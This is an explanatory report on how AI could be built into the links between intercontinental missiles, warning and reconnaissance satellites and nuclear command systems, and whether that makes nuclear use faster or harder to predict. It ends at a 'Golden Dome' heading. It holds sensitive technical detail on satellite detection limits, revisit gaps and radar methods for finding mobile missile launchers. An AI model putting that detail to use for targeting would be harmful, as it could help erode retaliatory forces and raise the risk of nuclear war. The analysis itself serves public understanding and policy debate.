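# How AI that links intercontinental missiles with space sensors could make nuclear use faster and harder to predict

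## What are intercontinental missiles, warning satellites and nuclear command systems?

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of at least 5,500 kilometres (Dodge, 2025). It carries nuclear warheads between continents in about 30 minutes. The United States, Russia and China have the largest ICBM forces. All three operate satellites that detect missile launches from the heat of the exhaust, and others that photograph an opponent's missile sites.

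Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. Armed forces have begun to add artificial intelligence to this system. The known uses sort data or assist staff, and no public account describes an AI system with authority to launch a missile. Integrating AI with ICBMs and space sensors therefore means changing the links between sensors, software, commanders and launch crews. Some analysts expect those changes to make nuclear use faster and harder to predict.

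### The flight of an ICBM

During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, rocket engines lift the missile out of the atmosphere and accelerate it to about seven kilometres per second. Infrared satellites can detect it best in this phase because the exhaust is far hotter than the ground behind it. In the midcourse phase, after the engines stop, the payload coasts through space for roughly twenty minutes, at heights that can exceed 1,000 kilometres. If the missile carries several warheads, a small manoeuvring stage called a bus releases them one after another on slightly different paths, sometimes with decoys. The terminal phase, from re-entry into the atmosphere to detonation, takes about a minute.

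The warhead's course is essentially fixed once the engines stop, because gravity is then the only force that matters much. The warhead follows part of an ellipse with the Earth's centre at one focus, and its position and velocity at engine cut-off determine where it lands. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, one extra metre per second at cut-off carries it about six kilometres further. The missile therefore has to do nearly all its steering during boost. A defender who measures the track soon afterwards can work out when the warheads will arrive, but only roughly where, because the bus can spread them over targets hundreds of kilometres apart. The Avangard, a glide vehicle that Russia mounts on a few of its ICBMs, is an exception because it manoeuvres inside the atmosphere on the way to its target.

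Nobody can recall an ICBM after launch. Deployed American missiles carry no device for destroying them in flight, so a launch cannot be undone if it turns out to be a mistake.

### Silos, trucks and submarines

A silo is a hardened underground tube. Its missile has permanent power and a direct line to commanders, so a crew can fire it within minutes, but the silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is. Road-mobile launchers are somewhat less ready to fire but easier to hide. These large trucks leave their garrisons for forests or tunnels and are safe as long as nobody finds them. Submarines are even harder to find and can fire from closer to their targets, which can cut the flight time to 15 minutes or less, but orders reach a submerged submarine more slowly than a silo. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 14 American missile submarines, each with up to 20 missiles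 and an average of 90 warheads.

The best public estimates of the three ICBM forces come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has 400 warheads on ICBMs and about 970 on submarines. Every American ICBM is a Minuteman III, a type more than fifty years old, and is kept in a silo. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Air Force test-fired an unarmed Minuteman III on 17 November 2026, shortly before a meeting that the White House said would touch on nuclear limits.

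Russia has about 324 nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) carrying some 892 warheads, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues. The entries in their table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) add up to 126 missiles in silos and 198 on mobile launchers.

China now has more ICBM launchers than either, but many may be empty. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 475 launchers and estimates that a little over 300 may have missiles. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but this does not rule it out. The split between silos and trucks in the table below follows from *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues,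 2026).

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475, perhaps a little over 300 with missiles |
| In silos | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile | none | 198 | 132 |
| Warheads for ICBMs | 400 on missiles | about 892 on missiles | about 409, nearly all in storage |
| Usual readiness | on alert, minutes from launch | silo missiles minutes from launch | "moderate" alert |

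All these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to check. New START, the treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged data on their forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The number of launchers a state has is a poor guide to how soon it could fire. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles kept at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China may have about 34 warheads on missiles, including those on submarines. That estimate rests partly on private remarks by American officials, and Kristensen and Korda say it carries considerable uncertainty.

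### Retaliation and the pressure to fire early

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A state has a strong reason not to attack if it expects the victim to have enough surviving weapons to destroy it in return. Those surviving weapons are the victim's second-strike force. A counterforce attack targets nuclear weapons and command systems, rather than cities, to shrink that force.

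Fixed silos are the obvious targets. Suppose that an attacker aims two warheads at each of the 400 American silos, and that each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the other. Each silo then has a 4 per cent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2), which leaves the president about 16 missiles. If the president orders a launch while the warheads are still in flight, all 400 are available. The 80 per cent figure is invented, but any plausible figure leaves a wide gap. That gap is the case for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before its warheads land. In a *USA Today* article that Nuclear Watch New Mexico republished, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association describes the effect on a president as a "use-or-lose logic". On this argument, a president could respond to a false warning with a catastrophic counterattack.

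The pressure to launch silo missiles before they are destroyed depends on what other nuclear forces a country has. The United States would still have its submarines at sea after losing every silo, so it could wait for proof of an attack and respond later. The attack in the example would also use up 800 warheads, about nine-tenths of those on Russia's ICBMs, and supporters of silos see forcing an attacker to use so many as a large part of the silos' value. Kristensen and colleagues note that both governments insist the ability to launch on warning is necessary and stabilising. Still, the time pressure comes from a decision to keep the silo missiles usable, and a state that trusts its submarines can decide to risk losing those missiles.

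Russia has less room to do so. ICBMs carry about half of its deployed strategic warheads, compared with roughly a quarter for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials worry that American long-range conventional weapons and missile defences threaten the survival of Russia's forces.

China has long relied on what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls "assured retaliation", which means surviving an attack and then striking back with the remaining weapons. Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to destroy every launcher in tunnels across China's mountains, so missiles need not be on alert in peacetime. The new silos fit this approach less well, and the Pentagon sees them, together with China's new warning satellites, as signs of a move to launch on warning. An exercise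 in November 2021 also suggests such a move. Organisers told a Chinese missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes, and the commander ordered an immediate launch instead of evacuating. It is unclear from the Chinese report of the exercise whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional, and Kristensen and colleagues do not regard such evidence as proof of a new doctrine.

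### Warning satellites and the command system

Launch on warning depends on the accuracy of the warning. A strategic warning system consists of the sensors and command centres that detect a missile attack on the homeland and report it to national leaders. Infrared satellites normally detect the launch first. Ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. The United States and Russia look for confirmation from both before acting, a practice called dual phenomenology. Heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so a fault or natural event that causes an error in one is unlikely to cause the same error in the other.

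*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review assigns to NC3: warning, which means detecting an attack and judging its character; adapting nuclear plans to the situation; connecting the president with advisers; carrying the president's orders to the forces; and managing those forces throughout. The paper also describes the "always/never" rule behind the design, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. These two requirements can conflict, because a procedure that makes a valid order quicker to execute can also leave less time to catch an invalid one.

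*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of them serve both conventional and nuclear operations. Because of this sharing, which analysts call entanglement, an attack on a satellite in a conventional war may look like the start of a nuclear one. Much of the equipment is old. General S. L. Davis, who heads the command in charge of American bombers and ICBMs, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the president's NC3 systems rest on Cold War-era architecture. Replacing these systems is the main opportunity to build AI into NC3.

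Outside researchers disagree on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI in NC3 is used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for targeting or advice in a crisis. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, mainly for warning and decision support. Because of secrecy, both have to infer from official statements and purchases.

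### Three kinds of AI

The programs called AI in this field have little in common, so we learn little about one by testing another.

A classifier assigns an observation to a category. It might analyse a bright spot in an infrared image, including how the spot changes over several seconds, and return a 97 per cent probability of a missile and 3 per cent for something else, such as a fire or sunlight on cloud. Engineers train the classifier on examples with known answers and choose the probability at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real launches but also causes more false alarms.

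Fusion and tracking software combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. A tracking program predicts where an object should be a moment later, compares the prediction with the next measurement, and corrects its estimate. Much of this software uses decades-old statistics and no machine learning. Newer versions add machine-learning components, which Saltini and colleagues expect to help separate real warheads from decoys. A typical error is to report two different objects as one after wrongly matching their readings. The same techniques can use images and radio signals to follow a missile truck on a road.

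Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. In a command post, one could condense a hundred intelligence reports into a page or draft options for a commander. Software that summarises or proposes but leaves the choice to a person is called decision support. A language model's errors in this role are harder to notice than a wrong label, because a false summary can read as well as a true one. Saltini and colleagues point to OpenAI's work with the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, where researchers with security clearances test its models on tasks that include nuclear scenarios, and to a classified evaluation of an Anthropic model. These are signs of official interest but weak evidence about NC3, because the laboratories research weapons and do not run the warning system or command the missiles.

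### Two claims and the evidence they need

The claim that AI in these links makes nuclear use faster would be supported by exercises in which leaders with AI assistance commit themselves sooner than leaders without it, or by a state that mounts warheads on missiles in peacetime because it trusts its new warning system. This would be stronger evidence than faster data processing, which doesn't establish the claim. An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive whatever computers the defender owns, so the president could use the minutes saved on analysis to think. AI could also create pressure to act before any launch. If software made mobile missiles easy to find, their owner would have a reason to fire them before losing them, and its adversary would have a reason to strike first. The claim would be weaker if leaders spent the saved minutes on another check, or if better sorting of signals prevented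 false alarms that would otherwise have set off preparations to launch.

The other claim is that nuclear use becomes harder to predict, both for an opponent and for a state's own leaders. Relevant evidence would include a language model that changes its advice when someone rewords the same crisis, or a warning whose basis the officers on duty cannot reconstruct. It would also include an opponent misjudging what the software can do, since satellites cannot observe software as they can missile silos. But erratic advice matters only if people act on it, and leaders in a crisis have always been hard to predict. A fair test would compare staff who use the software with staff who do the same work without it, and the claim fails if those using the software are more consistent.

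The claims that AI could make nuclear use faster and that it could make nuclear use harder to predict need separate evidence. For example, a standing order to fire whenever satellites and radars both indicate an attack would make nuclear use extremely fast but entirely predictable.

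## What can sensors in space see of a missile force?

AI in a warning or targeting system works only from sensor data, so it can't report what the satellites don't observe. Warning satellites detect launches, and their reports can start a decision about retaliation. Reconnaissance satellites look for missiles still on the ground, which could help an attacker destroy them. These two jobs need different instruments in different orbits, so a state can be good at detecting launches and poor at finding missile trucks.

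### How a satellite detects a launch

The exhaust plume of a large missile radiates on the order of a million watts of infrared light, much of it at wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide glow strongly. Cooler water vapour and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere absorb the same wavelengths. They block most of this radiation from the ground, so the Earth looks dark to a sensor that records only these wavelengths. They also block the plume's light at first, but once the missile has climbed about ten kilometres, usually within a minute of launch, the plume appears as a bright moving spot.

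The sensor measures heat and motion, and neither shows what the rocket carries. A rocket carrying a weather satellite can produce much the same plume as an ICBM. Analysts have to judge which it is from the launch site, the direction of flight and the number of launches.

Most warning satellites have worked from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over roughly the same part of it. From there it can continuously view about 42 per cent of the Earth's surface, but the distance limits the detail it can resolve and the light it can collect. The smallest separation that a telescope can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the telescope. For a half-metre telescope working at 2.7 micrometres, that is about 240 metres from geosynchronous orbit and 7 metres from a height of 1,000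 kilometres. The lower telescope also collects about 1,300 times as much light from the same source, so it can detect much dimmer objects.

A satellite at 1,000 kilometres, however, can see only about 7 per cent of the Earth's surface at once. It also moves so quickly that it can observe a given area for only about ten minutes, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Constant coverage therefore takes dozens or hundreds of satellites. The speed also makes it harder to separate the target from clutter, meaning unwanted signals from sources such as bright cloud and warm land, because the background sweeps across the sensor. Pentagon officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the planned low-orbit system. The agency that buys the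 satellites replied that its contractors had already shown that their clutter-removing software worked on several types of target.

Missiles flying between Russia and the United States would cross the Arctic, but a satellite above the equator views the far north at a shallow angle and cannot see the pole. Both countries therefore also use highly elliptical orbits, long ovals in which a satellite spends most of its time high above the northern hemisphere.

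### From a bright spot to a track

A single satellite can measure the direction of a missile's plume but not its distance, so the missile could be anywhere along the line of sight. If that line slopes at 45 degrees, misjudging the missile's height by 20 kilometres shifts its estimated horizontal position by 20 kilometres. Software can narrow the possible positions by comparing the plume's brightness and motion with those of known missiles, but this works less well for unfamiliar types.

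A second satellite gives a second line of sight, and the missile is where the two lines cross. The accuracy of that position depends heavily on the angle at which they cross. If each line is accurate to one kilometre and they cross at a right angle, the position is accurate to about one kilometre in every direction. If they cross at 10 degrees, the error along their shared direction grows to about eight kilometres. Two satellites close together are therefore little better than one for locating a missile, although the second is still a useful spare.

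The planned American low-orbit system would rely on such stereo viewing, with more than one satellite able to see any place on Earth at any time. In the design GAO describes, a processor on each satellite turns raw images into a flat track, which records the spot's position, motion across the field of view and brightness. Software on the ground combines the flat tracks from several satellites into one three-dimensional track. Successive positions give the missile's velocity, which the software needs to forecast the rest of an ordinary ICBM's flight.

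Tracking gets much harder after the missile's engines cut off. A warhead a few square metres in area and near room temperature radiates roughly a thousand watts, mostly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. The Earth is at a similar temperature, so the warhead hardly stands out against it. A satellite has a better chance of seeing the warhead if it looks past the edge of the Earth, against cold space. Otherwise, ground radars have to do the tracking.

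This loss matters less for warning than for missile defence. The boost phase has already shown that missiles are coming and roughly where they are going, but an interceptor needs the position of each warhead. Glide vehicles such as Russia's Avangard make both tasks harder, because their turns make the early track useless for predicting where they will go. Satellites can sometimes track them by the heat they generate as they fly through the air. *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* (Albon, 2024) reported one such success in June 2024, but the satellites were tracking the agency's own test vehicle, which is easier than tracking an unannounced launch.

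### American warning satellites in late 2026

The United States currently depends on the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Breaking Defense (2025) counted six SBIRS satellites in orbit, and GAO's total of ten includes sensors carried on other spacecraft. The Space Force retired the last two satellites of the previous generation, the Defense Support Program, in September 2026, 56 years after the first one launched (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). When that report was published, the service was still preparing to field the next generation.

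That next generation includes the geosynchronous satellites, the medium-orbit system and the first operational group of low-orbit satellites, all of which are behind schedule. The table combines the figures above with those from GAO's January report and its July review of major purchases, the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

| American programme | Orbit | Satellites | State of the programme |
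|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS | geosynchronous and elliptical | 6, plus sensors on other spacecraft | working |
| Next-Generation OPIR, geosynchronous | geosynchronous | 2 | first one complete; launch no earlier than October 2026 |
| Next-Generation OPIR, Polar | elliptical | 2 | launches planned for September 2028 and September 2030 |
| Medium-orbit system, first group | medium | 12 | launches planned for May 2027 and February 2028 |
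| Tracking Layer, Tranche 1 | low | 32 | first operational demonstration planned for January 2027 |
| Tracking Layer, Tranche 2 | low | 54 | launches planned from spring 2027 |
| Tracking Layer, Tranche 3 | low | 72 | launches planned from spring 2029 |

Overhead Persistent Infrared (OPIR) is the Pentagon's term for using satellites to watch continuously for heat. The four Next-Generation OPIR satellites directly succeed SBIRS and have more sensitive sensors. The infrared sensor for the first satellite arrived 13 months late. The satellite's launch then slipped another seven months because of a crowded launch calendar, and GAO found no spare time left in the schedule for either geosynchronous satellite. A satellite would also not enter service immediately after launch. The Polar programme, for comparison, allows 18 months between its first launch and acceptance for operations.

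The Polar satellites may never launch. In July, GAO found that they were on schedule, but the Space Force's fiscal 2027 budget request would cancel them after more than $3 billion has been spent, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program*. The service wants to cover the Arctic from lower orbits instead. Northern coverage would then depend on the SBIRS sensors already in elliptical orbit until the newer systems in low and medium orbits work.

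The Tracking Layer is the largest change. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is buying it in groups of satellites called tranches, about two years apart, and does not expect full capability until the first three tranches are working together. The system should be harder to destroy than the few geosynchronous satellites, which are valuable targets in predictable places, because losing one of its dozens of low-orbit satellites does limited damage. But each low-orbit satellite lasts only about five years, so the agency has to keep replacing them.

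There is still little evidence that the low-orbit design works. Tranche 0, a demonstration group with eight tracking satellites, followed a short-range ballistic missile through its flight. But an operator had to tell the sensor when to record, for ten minutes at a time, and the raw data took days to reach the ground. The contractor for one of the sensors told GAO that its satellites launched without the software for processing images on board, and that the first one received it only in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. Tranche 1 is therefore the agency's first attempt to detect launches automatically, and the agency ordered Tranches 2 and 3 before seeing the result.

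Tranche 1 will also have less coverage than the Pentagon once wanted. Raytheon had a contract for seven extra satellites to improve the view of the Indo-Pacific, but it asked to withdraw after underestimating the software work. The agency says the extra satellites were never part of its basic requirement.

Moving the data is also difficult. A tracking satellite will often be out of sight of a ground station, so it has to pass its tracks to other satellites by laser. By July 2025 only two of the four Tranche 0 manufacturers had linked their satellites to each other, and both had bought their laser terminals from the same supplier. Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) reported 63 operational relay satellites in orbit, half the planned network, and described the laser links as unproven. These satellites carry data and do not look for missiles, so their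 number reveals little about how much warning coverage exists.

In July 2026 the Space Force ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion as part of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence programme (Dinner 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). The orders went to L3Harris and Sierra Space and build on existing contracts, according to Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats*. The satellites will not improve missile warning until they are in orbit and connected.

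### Russian and Chinese warning satellites

Russia has launched six satellites of its current system, EKS, since 2015. Their elliptical orbits are good for watching American missile fields and northern waters. The satellites spend little time over the southern hemisphere, so they probably cover submarines in southern oceans less well. Some of the six may have failed, and Moscow does not publish their condition.

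Russia had no working warning satellites between 2014, when the last of its Soviet-designed satellites stopped working, and November 2015, when it launched the first EKS satellite. During that time it had only ground radars, with no second kind of sensor to check them against. Most of its earlier satellites could detect launches from land but not from the sea, a serious gap against an opponent with missile submarines.

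China's system is newer and less well understood. Outside observers believe that four satellites launched since 2017, mostly in geosynchronous orbit, belong to a warning series called Huoyan-1. They have inferred this, because Beijing describes the wider programme as communications technology tests. A handful of satellites in high orbits could watch the American missile fields continuously. But observers can't tell from the number of launches how many false alarms the satellites produce or how quickly a report reaches Chinese leaders. China would need to know both before relying on launch on warning.

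### Finding a missile before it launches

A missile on the ground has no exhaust plume to detect. Silos are still easy to find because they take years to build. Mobile launchers are harder to find, but four kinds of satellite can help.

An optical satellite with a telescope mirror 1.1 metres wide can take photographs from 600 kilometres up that distinguish points about a third of a metre apart. A missile truck about 20 metres long would span about 60 pixels, enough for an analyst to recognise the type. At a resolution of three metres, it would span about seven and might pass for an ordinary lorry. High-resolution cameras have narrow fields of view, often 10 to 15 kilometres across, so they are better at checking a suspected site than at searching a region. Optical satellites also need daylight and clear sky, and cloud covers about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment.

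Imaging radar works at night and through cloud because the satellite illuminates the ground itself, usually with microwaves a few centimetres long. From 800 kilometres away, a five-metre antenna alone could not distinguish objects less than about five kilometres apart. Synthetic aperture radar overcomes this limit by recording echoes along several kilometres of the satellite's path and combining them as if a single antenna that long had received them. The resulting image can be as sharp as a good photograph, but it is harder to interpret. Metal objects stand out, including metal decoys, and dense trees hide much of what is beneath them at these wavelengths.

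The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves. A truck driving towards the radar at 36 kilometres an hour would appear about one kilometre from its true position, often as a smear beside the road.

Moving-target radar detects a truck's motion by the frequency shift in its echo, which returns at a slightly higher frequency if the truck is approaching. But the satellite travels at about 7.5 kilometres per second, so the ground also seems to move, at different speeds in different parts of the beam. With a five-metre antenna and three-centimetre waves, the apparent speeds of still ground are spread over about 45 metres per second, and a truck moving at 10 metres per second can't be distinguished from it. For the same radar on an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second, the spread is only about 1.2 metres per second. A satellite therefore needs several receiving antennas in a row, so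 that software can compare their echoes and subtract whatever stayed still.

A radar of this kind can cover a wide area quickly, but it shows each moving vehicle only as a dot with a position and a speed, so a missile truck may look like any other heavy vehicle. If the truck stops, it disappears from the data. An operator would then want an imaging satellite to look at the place where the dot vanished, if one is overhead.

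Signals satellites intercept radio transmissions. If three of them receive the same signal at slightly different times, the differences show where it came from. Each satellite can cover a large area, and the signal may reveal which unit sent it. But the estimated position can be wrong by a kilometre or more, and missile crews can stop transmitting, use buried cables or set up decoy transmitters.

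### The gap between passes

These satellites usually fly in low orbits, where resolution is better and radar needs less power, so each one soon passes out of range. The revisit gap is the time until a satellite can next observe the same place. Suppose a satellite makes 15 orbits a day and can observe places up to 500 kilometres to either side of its path. It crosses the latitude of 55 degrees north, typical of Russia's mobile missile bases, 30 times a day, and each time it can observe a strip about 1,000 kilometres wide. The Earth is about 23,000 kilometres around at that latitude, so a given base comes within reach about 1.3 times a day (30 × 1,000 ÷ 23,000).

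Twenty-four such satellites would give about 31 opportunities a day, or one every 46 minutes on average. Radar could use most of them. Cameras could use only about five a day, because about half come in darkness and cloud spoils two-thirds of the rest. Passes can also bunch together, leaving some gaps longer than the average. Orbits are predictable, so a missile crew can plan to move when nothing is overhead. And because the sensor has to point somewhere within the strip, an opportunity to look at a base isn't enough to search the forest around it.

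More satellites shorten the gaps in coverage, and higher orbits can remove them, but with less detail. In 2023 China launched an imaging radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, into geosynchronous orbit. Its published resolution is about 20 metres, so an entire missile truck is about the size of one pixel.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the United States has closed the gap for mobile targets. The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, are developing radar satellites to track moving targets but publish little about what is in orbit. A related programme has stalled. In May 2025 the Space Development Agency set up a "Custody Layer" to detect and track targets that must be struck quickly, which could include missile trucks. Its officials could not tell GAO how or when the work would proceed, because it had no funding.

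## Where does AI enter between the sensor and the missile?

Data from a warning satellite passes through several stages before it can affect what happens to an ICBM. Computers process the signal, officers and software assess the threat, commanders prepare options for the president, planners assign weapons to targets, and a crew receives the order. Conventional software already does much of the work at each stage.

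The table covers American forces because Russia and China publish much less about theirs. An entry of "None confirmed" may reflect secrecy rather than an absence of AI.

| Stage | Conventional automation | AI in use | AI that officials are seeking | AI that analysts infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | alerts at preset thresholds | none confirmed | filters for false missile tracks | pattern recognition across sensors |
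| Threat assessment | calculation of tracks, impact areas and arrival times | none confirmed in nuclear warning | fusion of sensor data with intelligence reports | separation of warheads from decoys |
| Options for leaders | displays of prepared options and of force readiness | none confirmed | faster preparation of new options | recommended courses of action |
| Target assignment | target databases and planning software | target recognition in conventional forces | faster analysis of surveillance data | continuous re-ranking of nuclear targets |
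| Order to the crew | preformatted messages and remote retargeting | none confirmed | choice of the safest route for a message | rerouting of messages under attack |

AI could also reach nuclear planners without anyone buying it for them. Most NC3 systems serve conventional forces too, so a program that sorts satellite images for an air campaign might update a database that nuclear planners also use. Conventional forces already rely on such programs. Anthropic says the military has used its Claude model to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished.

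### From a signal to an alert

American warning software uses fixed rules to raise alerts. It compares incoming data with preset thresholds, such as a heat signal of a certain strength or a track that follows a ballistic path. According to Saltini and colleagues, a second, independent sensor system must also detect the threat before the alert goes to command centres, where officers check it against other sources. An engineer can read these rules and explain exactly why an alert occurred.

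A machine-learning classifier can use many measurements together, including combinations that no engineer thought of. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one attempt to use this ability, software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the Space Force. A false track can arise when tracking software joins unrelated signals, such as glints from several clouds, into one moving object. Northrop Grumman's software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile. Agahi's account dates from November 2026 but mentions no test result or delivery after 2024. The project is evidence of what the Space Force wanted two years ago, but it is unclear whether operators have the software now. Agahi calls the present warning systems semi-automated because operators still interpret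 the data and judge the threat.

Once an alert looks credible, a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the sensor feeds. Its software helps establish how many missiles are coming, where they will land and when. These calculations rely mostly on known physics and don't need machine learning. Other programs compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alert is genuine.

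That judgement is harder to automate. The laws of motion are enough to work out where ten missiles will land, but not why someone fired them. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had proved its worth, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Damchik works for the Army, not the warning system, so his remarks are only indirect evidence about nuclear warning. Still, they suggest that the military trusts AI more to recognise an object than to explain what an opponent is doing with it.

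### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The Pentagon is nevertheless trying to buy software that does some of this analysis. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to the request, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of missile and space threats.

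DIU wants the software because, it says, existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", to follow new threats and to keep their models of threats current. An ICBM's warheads and decoys are closely spaced just after the bus releases them. DIU also wants the software to find hidden patterns and predict how threats will behave. Such prediction is close to the analysis that Damchik said AI could not yet do.

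The results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. This limit excludes the time a satellite takes to collect the data and send it to the ground. A missile moving at seven kilometres per second travels 35 kilometres in five seconds and 14 in two. That difference matters for an interceptor that has to meet the missile, but much less for a president, because three seconds is one six-hundredth of a 30-minute flight. The time limit therefore fits missile defence better than a decision about retaliation.

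DIU specifies a data rate of 20 to 30 megabytes per minute, roughly that of one compressed high-definition video, which is surprisingly low for a system meant to handle "massive streams" of data. It also expects bursts of up to five gigabytes, which would take about three to four hours to process at the ordinary rate. During a burst, the software would have to work hundreds of times faster or choose what to process first, and a poor choice could delay the most important signal. The low ordinary rate also suggests that other programs would shrink the raw images before this software received them.

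Each alert would carry a confidence score. A score of 90 per cent is useful only if about nine in ten alerts with that score are correct. Developers can test this against rocket launches and missile tests, which are common, but they have no sample of real nuclear attacks. Scores that are reliable for single test launches may be unreliable for a large attack with decoys and jamming.

DIU would allow three ways of using the alerts. An analyst could approve each result, a person could supervise the software and step in when necessary, or other machines could act on the results automatically. For the automatic option, DIU wants direct connections to command-and-control software as well as displays for human operators. It is unclear which actions would be automatic, and firing an interceptor would be much more serious than pointing another satellite at a suspected launch. Peck quotes nothing that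 connects the software to nuclear launch.

Companies had until 24 September to respond, so the request describes a system DIU wants, not one that already works. An earlier DIU request, from February 2026, was for the sensors themselves. DIU wanted inexpensive ones that could tell decoys from real missiles, for use on satellites or interceptors, and planned to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

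### Options for the president

US Strategic Command runs American nuclear forces and prepares strike options for the president. It already has software that quickly presents options and their consequences, and other programs show which forces are ready without staff having to ask each unit.

Options that nobody planned in advance take longer to prepare. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes an example that General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command, gave in November 2024. If the president asked for something specific, Cotton wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes, rather than reply that the staff needed "a couple of hours" to work out how to do it. He proposed using AI for the preparatory work, such as sorting surveillance data and checking the status of forces, and said that it must never make the decision.

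A nuclear strike option takes time to build because its parts depend on one another. For each target, planners need a weapon that is ready and can reach it. They have to time the arrivals so that one explosion doesn't destroy the next warhead. They also have to consider the route, because an American ICBM on its way to China would fly over Russia, and Russian officers might mistake it for an attack on Russia. Planners may therefore prefer a submarine or a bomber. Conventional optimisation software can handle much of this once someone has expressed the targets and limits as numbers. AI could keep those numbers up to date. A language model might also translate a president's spoken request into limits that the planning software can use, although this is conjecture.

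Faster planning would give a president more options during an attack. A president who wants to respond before an ICBM lands cannot wait two hours for a new plan and has to choose from those already prepared. Software that produced a sound plan in two minutes could make a limited response possible when only larger ones had been prepared, but it could also make a president more willing to act before the attack was certain.

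Strategic Command has since made AI part of its official plans. Cotton's 2025 statement to Congress was the command's first to include a section on AI in NC3, according to Saltini and colleagues. He called AI "central" to modernising the system and listed its uses as data processing, faster sharing with allies and decision support. He said human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that in 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described integrating AI and autonomous systems as one of several modernisation efforts under way.

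These statements are good evidence of what the command wants but weak evidence of what it has, so analysts often have to guess. Saltini and colleagues, for instance, expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI for sensor fusion and decision support. They base this on the link's specifications and on official statements about what NC3 will need. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI in its description of the link. The inference is reasonable, but it could be wrong for any particular piece of equipment.

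Officials consistently say a human will stay in the loop, but they don't always mean the same thing. At a conference in March 2025, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force said the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. On the same panel, Major General Ty Neuman gave the human a different task, making sure the data was right, because corrupted data could make an AI's output untrustworthy without anyone being able to tell. Trevithick quotes both officers.

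A president cannot personally check sensor data, and an officer can check it only against a source that doesn't depend on the same software. A promise that the president will decide therefore offers little protection against bad data. In a February 2026 statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon promised a human in the loop on decisions about "whether to employ nuclear weapons". AI could still influence which targets the president sees and how quickly the options arrive.

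### Golden Dome

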